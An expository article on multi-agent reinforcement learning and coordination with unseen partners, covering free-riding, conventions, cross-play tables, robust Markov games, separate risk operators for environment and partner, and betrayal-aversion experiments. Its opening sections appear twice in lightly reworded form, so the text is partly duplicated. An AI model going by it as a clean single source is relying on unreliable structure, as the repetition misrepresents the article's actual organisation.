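# Cooperating with unseen partners: robustness to other agents' deviations in multi-agent learning

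## Why agents trained together fail with new partners

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error while acting in a shared world. When the agents have a common goal, researchers usually train them together, and the resulting teams can become very good. But a team often fails when one member is replaced by an unseen partner, meaning one that took no part in the training, even if that partner is just as skilled. The unseen partner may be a person, another developer's agent, or an agent from a second run of the same training program with different random numbers. Designers of warehouse robots, or of cars that share the road with other firms' cars, cannot choose these partners in advance, so they need agents that can work with unseen ones.

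### A kitchen with two cooks

Suppose two cooks share one pot. A soup is worth 1 point to each of them, whoever makes it. Making it means fetching onions, which costs the cook who does the walking 0.4. Each cook decides whether to work or to wait without knowing the other's choice. This is a game in the technical sense: a set of players, a set of actions for each, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for every combination of actions. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, use a game with exactly these numbers, and the name "free-rider game" fits it. One player's payoffs are:

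| Own choice | Partner contributes | Partner does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Do not contribute | 1 | 0 |

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given what it observes. In this game, a policy is the probability that a cook works. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. This game has three. In the first, one cook works and the other waits. The worker's payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0 if it stopped working, and the waiter's would fall from 1 to 0.6 if it started. The second reverses the roles. In the third, each cook works with probability 0.6, which makes working and waiting equally good for the other, and nobody makes soup 16% of the time.

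A Markov game models agents that make a series of decisions as the state of the game changes. In a cooking game, the state includes where the cooks stand and how many onions are in the pot. At each step the agents observe the state and act, a transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function assigns a reward. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the two-player cooperative version by its states, actions, transition rule, shared reward, starting states and length. J(π₁, π₂) is the total reward that two agents can expect when the first follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. Reinforcement learning searches for policies with a high expected total by playing many rounds and making the actions that led to reward more likely.

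### Self-play, cross-play and the checkerboard

Self-play means training or testing agents with the partners they learned alongside. In a fully cooperative game, self-play training chooses π₁ and π₂ together to maximize J(π₁, π₂). This objective includes no other partners, so training does not penalize a π₁ that scores perfectly with π₂ and zero with everyone else.

Cross-play tests for this failure by pairing an agent with partners from other training runs, algorithms or sources. Researchers collect the scores in a table with one row per agent and one column per partner. In the layout used here, the diagonal shows how agents score with the partners they trained with, and the other cells show how they score with new partners. If scores are high on the diagonal and low elsewhere, the agents have learned little beyond how to play with their training partners.

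Suppose agents A and B learned the free-rider game together in one run, and C and D learned it together in another. A and C learned to work, while B and D learned to wait. Each cell below shows the sum of the two players' payoffs, with the columns ordered so that training partners meet on the diagonal.

| | B (waits) | A (works) | D (waits) | C (works) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (works)** | **1.6** | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
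| **B (waits)** | 0 | **1.6** | 0 | 1.6 |
| **C (works)** | 1.6 | 1.2 | **1.6** | 1.2 |
| **D (waits)** | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | **1.6** |

Every pair of a worker and a waiter scores 1.6. Two workers make soup but score less because both walk, and two waiters make nothing. Four of the cells below 1.6 pair an agent with a copy of itself. The eight cells that pair agents from different runs average 1.1, compared with 1.6 for agents trained together, but the drop differs between agents. A, a worker, earns 0.6 with any partner. B, a waiter, earned 1 in training, the highest payoff available in the kitchen, but earns nothing with D, another waiter.

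Qu and colleagues observed this pattern in a larger kitchen, laid out as a grid. The team earns 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot, while each agent loses 0.2 points for every move and 2 for a collision. The researchers trained pairs with independent proximal policy optimisation, a standard method in which each agent improves its own policy. In every pair, one agent ended up avoiding movement and relying on the other's work.

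### Free-riding

The kitchens above belong to a family that economists know as public goods games. Each player's payoff is a shared reward minus a private cost:

u_i = R(a) − c_i(a_i)

Here a is the joint action of all players, the reward R is the same for everyone, and the cost c_i depends only on what player i does. Free-riding means leaving costly effort to the partner while sharing the reward. Qu and colleagues measure its degree, δ, as the difference between the two players' expected costs in equilibrium. δ is 0.4 when one cook works and the other waits, and 0 when each works with probability 0.6.

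The payoff table shows why training drifts toward the lopsided outcome. The expected reward for waiting equals the probability that the partner works, while the reward for working is always 0.6. Suppose both cooks start out working with probability 0.6, and early in training one happens to work slightly more often. Waiting is now better for the other cook, who starts to work less. That makes working better for the first cook, who works even more, and the difference grows until one cook does everything. The other gets no practice at fetching onions, which does no harm until it is paired with a new partner who also waits.

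Something similar may happen even without private costs. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a purely shared reward and still found that agents trained from the start with a competent model of a human often never learned to play well and left the model to earn the reward alone. The agents had settled into a poor habit that already earned reward, even though doing less saved them no effort.

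### Conventions

An agent that does its share of the work can also fail with a new partner because the two learned different conventions. A convention is an arbitrary agreement that works only if both agents follow it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of two robots on a collision course, which can both swerve left or both swerve right. Either rule works, but a robot that learned one can collide with a robot that learned the other. The robots could also slow down, which takes longer but depends less on an agreement.

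*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained together in self-play settles on one of the nine and scores the full point, but another pair may settle on a different one. Because nothing distinguishes the nine levers, strangers who aim for the full point match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average, whereas strangers who both pick the tenth lever score 0.9. Training that maximises the team's own score will never lead to the tenth lever, because 0.9 is less than 1.

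Conventions and free-riding can look alike in a cross-play table. With nine equivalent levers, most pairs of agents from different runs fail, so scores are low nearly everywhere off the diagonal. But if there are only two conventions and half of the runs settle on each, the scores can form a checkerboard, as they can with free-riding. So I would not infer free-riding from the pattern alone. One also has to check how much effort each agent puts in, since both sides may do the same amount of work under a convention like the robots'.

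## Why agents trained together fail with new partners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error while acting in a shared world. When the agents have a common goal, researchers usually train them together, and the resulting teams can become very good. But the team often fails when one member is replaced by an unseen partner, meaning one that took no part in the training, even if the new partner is just as skilled. The unseen partner may be a person, another developer's agent, or an agent from a second run of the same training program with different random numbers. Designers of warehouse robots, or of cars that share the road with other firms' cars, cannot choose these partners in advance, so they need agents that can work with unseen ones.

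### A kitchen with two cooks

Suppose two cooks share one pot. A soup is worth 1 point to each of them, whoever makes it. Making it means fetching onions, which costs the cook who does the walking 0.4. Each cook decides whether to work or to wait without knowing the other's choice. This is a game in the technical sense: a set of players, a set of actions for each, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for every combination of actions. The numbers match an example in Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, and "free-rider game" is a fair name for it. One player's payoffs are:

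| Own choice | Partner contributes | Partner does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Do not contribute | 1 | 0 |

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given what it observes. In this game, a policy is just a probability of working. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. The kitchen game has three equilibria. In one, the first cook works and the second waits. The first cook's payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0 if it stopped working, and the second's would fall from 1 to 0.6 if it started. Swapping their roles gives the second equilibrium. In the third, each cook works with probability 0.6, which makes working and waiting equally good, and nobody makes soup 16% of the time.

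A Markov game models a task that takes more than one decision, such as cooking, as a series of changing states. In cooking, the state includes where the cooks stand and how many onions are in the pot. At each step, the agents observe the state and act, a transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function assigns a reward. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the two-player cooperative version by its states, actions, transition rule, shared reward, starting states and length. J(π₁, π₂) is the total reward that two agents can expect when the first follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. Reinforcement learning searches for policies with a high total by playing many rounds and making the actions that led to reward more likely.

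### Self-play, cross-play and the checkerboard

Self-play means training or testing agents with the partners they learned alongside. In a fully cooperative game, training this way means choosing π₁ and π₂ together to maximize J(π₁, π₂). This objective includes no other partners, so a policy π₁ that scores perfectly with π₂ and zero with everyone else is still optimal under it.

Cross-play tests for this failure by pairing an agent with partners from other training runs, algorithms or sources. Researchers collect the scores in a table with one row per agent and one column per partner. If the original pairs are on the diagonal, those cells show training performance and the rest show performance with new partners. High scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere mean that the agents have learned little beyond how to play with their training partners.

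This example uses four agents in the free-rider game. A and B trained together in one run, and C and D trained together in another. A and C learned to work, while B and D learned to wait. The table below shows the sum of the two players' payoffs, with the columns ordered so that training partners meet on the diagonal.

| | B (waits) | A (works) | D (waits) | C (works) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (works)** | **1.6** | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
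| **B (waits)** | 0 | **1.6** | 0 | 1.6 |
| **C (works)** | 1.6 | 1.2 | **1.6** | 1.2 |
| **D (waits)** | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | **1.6** |

A worker and a waiter together earn 1.6. Two workers make soup but both lose some payoff for walking, and two waiters make nothing. (Four of the cells with two workers or two waiters pair an agent with a copy of itself.) The eight cells that pair agents from different runs average 1.1, compared with 1.6 for agents trained together, but the effect differs between agents. A earns 0.6 with any partner, while B, which earned 1 in training, the highest payoff available in the kitchen, earns nothing with D.

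Qu and colleagues studied a checkerboard grid in a larger kitchen. The team earns 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot, while each agent loses 0.2 points for every move and 2 for a collision. The researchers trained pairs of agents with independent proximal policy optimisation, a standard method in which each agent improves its own policy. In every pair, one agent ended up avoiding movement and relied on the other to do the work.

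### Free-riding

Both kitchens belong to a family that economists know as public goods games. Each player's payoff is a shared reward minus a private cost:

u_i = R(a) − c_i(a_i)

Here a is the joint action of all players, R is the same for everyone, and c_i depends only on what player i does. Free-riding means leaving the work to the partner while sharing the reward. Qu and colleagues measure the degree of free-riding as δ, the difference between two players' expected costs in equilibrium. δ is 0.4 when one cook works and the other waits, and 0 when each works with probability 0.6.

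Training drifts toward the lopsided outcome because small early differences between the cooks grow. The payoff for waiting is the probability that the partner works, and the payoff for working is always 0.6. Suppose both cooks start by working with probability 0.6, and one of them, by chance, begins to work a little more often. Waiting is now the better choice for the other cook, so it works less. Working then becomes the better choice for the first cook, so it works even more, until it does everything. The waiting cook gets no practice at fetching onions, which becomes a problem when it meets another cook that waits.

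Agents can also leave the work to a partner when effort carries no private penalty. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, gave agents a purely shared reward. In most of their kitchens, agents that trained from the start with a competent model of a human never learned to play well and let the model earn the reward alone. These agents had settled into a poor habit that already earned reward.

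### Conventions

An agent can also try to cooperate with a new partner and fail because the two follow different conventions. A convention is an arbitrary agreement between agents that works only if both follow it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of two robots on a collision course that can swerve left or right. Either rule works if both robots learned it, but they may collide if they learned different ones. They could also slow down, which takes longer but depends less on an agreement.

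*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained in self-play settles on one of the nine and scores the full point, but another pair settles on a different one. Since nothing distinguishes the nine levers, strangers who aim for the full point match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both picked the tenth lever, but training that maximises the team's own score favours the other nine because they are worth more.

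Conventions and free-riding can both produce a checkerboard of good and bad scores in a cross-play table. Conventions can do this when there are only two and half of the training runs settle on each. With nine equivalent levers, most pairs of agents from different runs fail, so the scores are bad nearly everywhere off the diagonal. To establish that a checkerboard comes from free-riding, one has to check how much effort each agent puts in.

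### Where the problem got its names

Researchers still use the vocabulary of the field's founding papers. One of these, *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010), challenged the field to build an agent that could join teammates it had never met. Its opening example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where bystanders without a common language have to work out who calls an ambulance and who knows first aid. The paper also proposed a test for this "ad hoc" teamwork. An evaluator draws a competent team from a pool, replaces a random member with the candidate and records the team's score. The evaluator repeats this over many tasks and compares the totals of different candidates.

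Carroll and colleagues studied this question in 2019 using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, plate the soup and serve it, and each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The researchers trained some agents by self-play, some in a small population, and another with a model that imitated recorded human play. They then tested the agents with a stand-in for a new human, a second imitation model built from separate recordings. The self-play agents did extremely well with each other, but in this test they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. Some of their conventions were easy to spot. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and stood waiting there while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they usually relied on traffic flowing one way, and kept colliding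 with the human until the human gave way.

With 60 real people, the differences were smaller but in the same direction. Carroll and colleagues guess that they were smaller because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the imitation model could not do. The agent trained with a human model beat the self-play agent overall (p = .01), although it was clearly ahead in only three of the five kitchens. That result excludes games in which participants mostly got in the agent's way. With those games included, the advantage falls just short of significance (p = .06).

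Self-play had by then produced champions at Go and StarCraft, but those games are competitive. A competitive agent prepares for a strong opponent, so an opponent's mistake can only help it. In the paper's example, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7. A cooperative agent counts on a good partner, and when it aims for 8 points and the partner errs, it gets 1, the worst possible result. *Human-AI Collaboration*, a commentary by one of the study's authors, says that self-play in competitive games should move toward a policy that guarantees a certain reward against any opponent, but that it has no such property in cooperative games.

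In 2020 Hu and colleagues studied a stricter problem called zero-shot coordination. Designers know the game but cannot agree on a strategy. Each trains an agent alone, and the agents then play together with no time to learn about each other. Ad hoc teamwork, by contrast, allows learning during play, and the teammates can be anybody. Their main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents trained with one self-play method averaged 23.97 of 25 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method.

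Good cross-play scores with similarly trained agents are weak evidence that a bot will play well with people. In the same paper, twenty members of a board game club played with a self-play bot that scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. The people averaged 9.15 with that bot, and 15.75 with a bot trained by other-play, a method that stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels.

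*Overcooked* has since become a standard test, with over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination by Zhang and colleagues' count. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents for each of the five original kitchens and measured the gap directly:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 |
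| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 |

Two kitchens have almost no gap, probably because there are few high-scoring ways to play them. The gap is large in the others, and Gessler and colleagues attribute most of it to situations the agents had never met in training, and a smaller part to clashing conventions. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that agents from separate runs do have different conventions in this game. When holding an onion below a pot in Counter Circuit, some preferred to walk left and others to turn to the pot.

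### The stag hunt

An agent that cannot know its partner might try to depend on it less, but the wider the range of partners it has to be ready for, the less it can coordinate with any of them. The discussion of *Human-AI Collaboration* includes a simple case in which two players must say the same word, "heads" or "tails". An agent can probably manage this with a human, but it has no hope of doing so with an arbitrary partner.

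The stag hunt, a game based on a story from Rousseau, illustrates this tension. Two hunters separately choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and get 4 each. Either can catch a hare without the other's help and get 2. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing.

| Own choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 2 | 2 |

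Both players hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced two ways of ranking such equilibria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium, here stag, is the best one for everyone. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer one when the other player's choice is in doubt. In a symmetric game with two actions, one can find it by assuming that the partner is equally likely to choose either and comparing the actions' expected payoffs. The expected payoff for stag is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, and for hare it is also 2.

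If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p, while hunting hare yields 2. Stag is therefore better only when p is above one half, and neither equilibrium is strictly risk-dominant. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare needs to give only a little extra weight to the bad outcome to choose hare. If the hare were worth 2.5, hunting hare would be risk-dominant, and p would have to exceed 0.625 for stag to be better.

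The free-rider game and the stag hunt each have one action that gives the same reward whatever the partner does. These are contributing to the cooking, which gives 0.6, and hunting hare, which gives 2. A player that prepares for the worst from its partner will therefore contribute to the cooking, but it will also hunt hare and give up the stag.

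## Uncertainty about the environment and uncertainty about the partner

A player can prepare for the worst case in its environment as well as in its partner's behavior. Environment uncertainty means not knowing the rewards or how the world responds to a given joint action. For example, onions may take longer to fetch than expected, or a stag may have less meat on it. Strategic uncertainty means not knowing how the other agents will act. Most work on robust multi-agent learning deals with environment uncertainty. The mathematics is similar in both cases, but an agent that is robust to environment uncertainty may still cope poorly with an unfamiliar partner.

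### Folding the partner into the environment

In a two-player Markov game, P(s′ | s, a_i, a_j) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a_i and its partner takes a_j. Suppose the partner follows a policy π_j that depends only on the current state and never changes. The agent can then average over the partner's actions:

P′(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ_{a_j} π_j(a_j | s) P(s′ | s, a_i, a_j)

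The same average turns the reward r(s, a_i, a_j) into r′(s, a_i). Neither function now depends on the partner's action, so the agent faces an ordinary single-learner problem. For example, suppose a pot fills if at least one cook works, and the partner works with probability 0.6. The pot then fills for certain if the agent works, and with probability 0.6 if it waits. An agent that could not see its partner would treat that 0.6 probability as a property of the environment.

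Treating the partner as part of the environment is exact as long as the partner's policy stays the same. Independent learning, in which each agent treats the others this way, relies on this. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, point out that their games between risk-averse players reduce to risk-averse single-agent learning if the other agents are treated as part of an unknown environment. So a designer could take any method that guards against errors in the transition model P, apply it to P′, which includes the partner's policy, and hope that it also covers uncertainty about the partner.

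### What the folded model leaves out

Partners that learn change their policies over time. When one cook starts waiting more often, the other cook's P′ changes, even though the onions, pots and walls have not moved. The other cook's earlier experience then reflects a policy its partner no longer follows.

A partner may also respond to the agent. Suppose the other cook copies whatever the agent did in the previous round. If the agent works in a random 60% of rounds, so does the copier, and the agent records a pot that fills itself 60% of the time. The agent would then expect to earn 0.6 per round by waiting in every round. But once it starts waiting, the copier stops working one round later, and the agent earns nothing from then on. The designer could fix the model by adding the previous round's actions to the state, but would have to guess how far back the partner's memory goes.

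In equilibrium models, the partner's policy depends even on the agent's own payoffs, whereas the chance of slipping on a slippery floor does not. In the mixed equilibrium of the free-rider game, the other cook works with probability 0.6 because this makes the agent indifferent between working and waiting. If the agent's cost of fetching onions rises from 0.4 to 0.5, working earns it only 0.5, and the other cook's equilibrium probability of working falls to 0.5, even though the other cook's own costs have not changed.

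Finally, the partner is the same agent in every state. Suppose a robot has to carry a meal through two narrow corridors, and in each it meets the same person coming the other way. They collide unless both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. The delivery is worth 10, each collision subtracts 4, and a detour around the corridors is worth 7. The person always keeps left or always keeps right, but the robot does not know which. It can pick left or right with equal probability in the first corridor, see which side the person takes, and match it in the second. It then averages half a collision and a payoff of 8, which is better than the detour.

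Robust learning methods usually choose the worst case separately at each state, because this lets them work backward one step at a time. Here, the worst case could be a person who keeps left in the first corridor and right in the second. What the robot saw in the first corridor then doesn't help it in the second, and the best it can do is toss a coin in each. It expects one collision and a payoff of 6, so it takes the detour. Many methods also choose the worst case separately for each action. In P′, the worst case is then a person who steps to the wrong side whichever side the robot picks, as if the person had seen the coin land.

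| How the worst case is chosen | Robot's best guaranteed expected payoff in the corridors |
|---|---|
| Once for the whole trip | 8 |
| Separately for each corridor | 6 |
| Separately for each corridor and each action of the robot | 2 |

Nobody who keeps to one side behaves as the last two rows assume, so the robot gives up the better route to guard against a person who cannot exist. The assumption is often more reasonable for physical disturbances, since a wet patch in one corridor may not help much in predicting the state of the floor in the next.

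### Robust games and robust Markov games

Aghassi and Bertsimas introduced robust games in 2006 for players who do not know the payoffs exactly. Each player has a set of payoff tables, any of which could be the true one. To judge a strategy, the player works out its expected payoff under every table and keeps the lowest. Huang, Pham and Haskell (2019), in *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences*, summarise the idea as each player optimising against the worst-case expected cost. In symbols, player i's equilibrium strategy maximises

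min_{u ∈ U_i} E[u(a_i, a_j)], with a_i drawn from π_i and a_j drawn from π_j*

where U_i is the set of possible payoff tables and π_j* is the other player's equilibrium strategy. The worst case ranges over u only. Each player doubts the payoffs and has complete confidence in how the other will play.

In 2020, Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to multi-agent reinforcement learning with uncertain rewards and transition probabilities. In their model, a robust Markov game, an agent picks the policy at each state that maximizes the worst-case sum of immediate reward and future value. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2023) gives the equilibrium condition for a version that also covers noise in agents' observations and in the actions they carry out. That condition also holds the other agents'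 policies at their equilibrium values while an agent looks for its best response.

Noise in actions comes closest to a partner's deviation because it affects every agent's moves, but it describes a partner who has the right plan and carries it out imprecisely. In their experiments, Agrawal and colleagues draw the noise from a normal distribution cut off at two standard deviations, and increase it each time the agents learn to succeed at the current level. A cook trained this way might learn that its partner sometimes misses the pot, but it would not learn that some partners prefer the other pot.

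*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small error about the environment can have a large effect on the outcome. Its example is a game between a fisherman and the police. The game's state is the number of punishments the fisherman has received, and the fisherman loses the licence at 100. Two cities differ only in one parameter of the environment, which is 0.049 in the first and 0.051 in the second. The Nash equilibrium computed for the first city ends with a lost licence, and the one computed for the second ends with no punishment. The robust equilibrium is consistent across the two cities.

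To build the robust version, the designer starts with an estimated transition rule P⁰, usually from a simulator. For each time step, state and joint action, agent i then guards against every distribution over next states that lies within a distance σ_i of the estimate. Shi and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If a plate reaches the counter with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1, σ_i = 0.05 means preparing for a probability of falling of up to 0.15. The value of a state to agent i is

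V_i(s) = E_{a∼π(s)} [ r_i(s, a) + min_P Σ_{s′} P(s′) V_i(s′) ]

where the minimum runs over the distributions within σ_i of P⁰(· | s, a). The average over the joint action a, which includes the partner's action, sits outside the minimum. The worst case can change what happens after the two cooks have acted, but not what either of them does. Agents can also fear different things. Shi and colleagues describe the result as a game of 2n players, with one imagined adversary for each of the n agents, and note that a game of pure conflict can stop being one when the two sides prepare for different worlds.

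Their algorithm has two stages. It first draws the same number of sample transitions for every time step, state and joint action, and estimates P⁰ from the frequencies. Then it works backward from the last step. At each state, it computes the worst-case value of every joint action for every agent, treats these values as the payoff table of a one-shot game, solves that game for an equilibrium, and passes the equilibrium values back to the step before. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples it needs is

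S H³ (A₁ × … × A_n) / η² × min(H, 1/σ_min)

Here S is the number of states, H the number of steps, A_i the number of actions available to agent i, and σ_min the smallest σ_i. The accuracy η is the most that any agent could still gain by changing its policy alone. For very small σ_min, the requirement grows with H⁴, as it does in an ordinary Markov game. It falls for larger σ_min, and with 100 steps and σ_min = 0.1 it is ten times lower. This is because, in the worst case, a share σ_i of the probability can move to the worst state at every step, so the values of different states differ by at most about 1/σ_i, and there is less to estimate.

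Shi and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least as many samples as the same expression gives with the largest A_i in place of the product. The method is therefore close to optimal except in how its sample requirement depends on the number of actions. For two cooks with six actions each, the product is 36 and the largest A_i is 6. For four cooks, the product is 1,296 and the largest A_i is still 6. The samples record what the world does after each joint action, including joint actions that no pair of cooks would ever choose, but they contain no information about a partner's habits. The equilibrium calculation determines the partner's behaviour. Mazumdar and colleagues likewise describe the earlier literature on robust multi-agent learning as covering uncertainty about the environment but not about opponents' strategies.

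### Safe against the world, exposed to the partner

In the stag hunt, an agent's choice can be robust to errors in its payoffs and still depend entirely on its partner. Suppose the partner hunts stag, so that stag earns 4 and hare earns 2, but each payoff could be off by up to 0.9. Stag still earns at least 3.1 and hare at most 2.9, so stag remains the best choice whatever the error. But if the partner switches to hare, the stag hunter earns about 0, when hunting hare would have earned about 2, with the same possible error in each payoff.

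The opposite is true in the free-rider game. Suppose the agent expects its partner to work with probability 0.5. Its best estimate is that fetching onions would reduce its reward by 0.4, but the reduction could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7.

| Own choice | Best estimate | Highest cost | Partner never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Working protects an agent against any change in its partner, but not if the cost of working rises. In the same kitchen, an agent that guards only against a higher cost will wait, while one that guards only against changes in its partner will work.

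The effect on the pair can be worse than the effect on one agent. If both cooks guard against the highest cost, each values working at 0.3, so in the mixed equilibrium of the robust game each works with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6. The probability that nobody makes soup rises from 16% to 49%. Robustness to the environment makes these cooks less cooperative and therefore worse partners for a stranger. The result would differ if the agents were unsure of the value of the soup instead of the cost, because both working and waiting would then look worse.

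### Two risk operators in one recursion

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, handle both kinds of uncertainty but keep them apart. Their reason is that the environment is random in the same way throughout, while the randomness that comes from other players changes as those players change their strategies. Each agent therefore has two risk operators. A risk operator takes a random payoff and returns a single number that gives extra weight to the bad outcomes. One common choice, entropic risk, gives

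ρ[X] = −(1/τ) ln E[exp(−τX)]

When τ is close to 0, this is the ordinary average of X. As τ grows, it approaches the lowest value that X can take. The agent applies one operator to the next state and the other to the partner's action:

Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) = r_i(s, a_i, a_j) + ρ_env[V_i(s′)], with s′ drawn from P(· | s, a_i, a_j)

V_i(s) = ρ_partner[Σ_{a_i} π_i(a_i | s) Q_i(s, a_i, a_j)], with a_j drawn from π_j(· | s)

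Q_i is the value of a joint action, and V_i is the value of a state before anyone has acted. (Gonzales and colleagues also reward some randomness in play, which these lines leave out.) The calculation works backward from the last step. At each step, the environment operator uses future values to compute the value of each joint action, and the partner operator uses those results to compute the value of the state. That value then enters the environment operator for the step before.

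Suppose the last step is the free-rider game, the partner works with probability 0.6, and τ is 2 for both operators. Working is worth 0.6 because it earns that for certain. Waiting earns 1 if the partner works and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.6, but the partner operator gives it a value of −½ ln(0.6e⁻² + 0.4), or about 0.37. The cautious cook therefore works, and the state is worth 0.6. In the step before, the cook has to cross a slippery floor. It reaches the kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise earns nothing. The crossing is worth 0.54 on average, but the environment operator gives it a value of −½ ln(0.9e^(−1.2) + 0.1), or about 0.50. If the designer wants caution only about the partner and sets the environment's τ to 0, the value of the crossing returns to 0.54, and the cook still works when it reaches the kitchen.

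In the second line, the agent averages over its own random choices before it applies the partner operator, so it is not averse to its own randomness. Mazumdar and colleagues do the same, because earlier work had shown that there may be no equilibrium if players are averse to all the randomness in a game, including their own. Huang and colleagues name both sources of risk but apply a single risk measure to the joint distribution of all agents' actions and the next state, so a designer cannot make an agent averse to risk from its partner but not to risk from the environment. They prove that equilibria exist under certain conditions on the measure.

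The alternation also determines how errors spread. Gonzales and colleagues bound their algorithm's regret, which is the total, over all training rounds, of what an agent could have gained by switching to its best response. Errors in the environment operator enter the bound directly, while errors in the partner operator are first multiplied by a constant that measures how much the environment operator can magnify differences, because the partner's value has to pass through that operator to reach the step before. For entropic risk this constant is at most 1, so the errors add up but do not compound. The paper's main experiments compare levels of caution and do not compare two operators with a single joint one, so the case for separating them is so far theoretical.

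The partner operator can also be read as a worst case over partner behaviours near the expected one, with a penalty for larger deviations. This reading leads to the equilibria in the next section.

### Do people treat the two risks differently?

Economists have tested whether people mind a risk more when it comes from another person than when it comes from chance. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, offered participants in the Boston area a choice between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid $15 or $8. The gamble came in three versions:

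- In the decision problem, a lottery settled the outcome, and nobody else was involved.
- In the risky dictator game, a lottery settled the outcome, and a passive second person received $15 when the chooser got $15, and $22 when the chooser got $8.
- In the trust game, the payoffs were the same as in the risky dictator game, but the second person decided between the two outcomes.

Each chooser, without knowing the probability of the good outcome, stated the lowest probability at which they would take the gamble. If the true probability was at least that high, they got the gamble, and otherwise they got the $10. Since the answer could not affect the true probability, choosers had no reason to misstate their minimum. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, the right answer is 2/7, or about 0.29. The experimenters ran the trust game first, found that 9 of the 31 second players chose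 the fair split, and used that proportion, about 0.29, as the probability of the good outcome in the lotteries.

| Version | Choosers | Average minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Decision problem | 25 | 0.37 |
| Risky dictator game | 29 | 0.32 |
| Trust game | 31 | 0.54 |

The difference between the trust game and the risky dictator game is significant (p < 0.01), but the difference between the two lotteries is not. Having a second person choose the outcome therefore affected decisions much more than having a second person receive a payoff. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute this to betrayal aversion, the distress people feel when someone lets them down, beyond the money they lose. They acknowledge that their data also fit a dislike of giving up control or of having to judge a stranger's character. They favor betrayal aversion because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers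 who had shirked, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

In *Betrayal aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) repeated the experiment with 688 students in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, and combined the results with the American ones. On average, people asked for a probability 0.15 higher in the trust game than in the risky dictator game. The gap ranged from 0.08 in Brazil to 0.25 in Oman. It was not significant in Brazil or China, and was significant only at the 10% level in Switzerland. The paper also gives a formula for how much betrayal hurts. If the good outcome of a lottery is worth 1 and the bad one 0, and a betrayal is worth −b, the minimum probability rises from s in the lottery to (s + b)/(1 + b) in the trust game. With the American averages of 0.32 and 0.54, b is about 0.48. Being betrayed would then hurt about half as much as getting $8 instead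 of $15.

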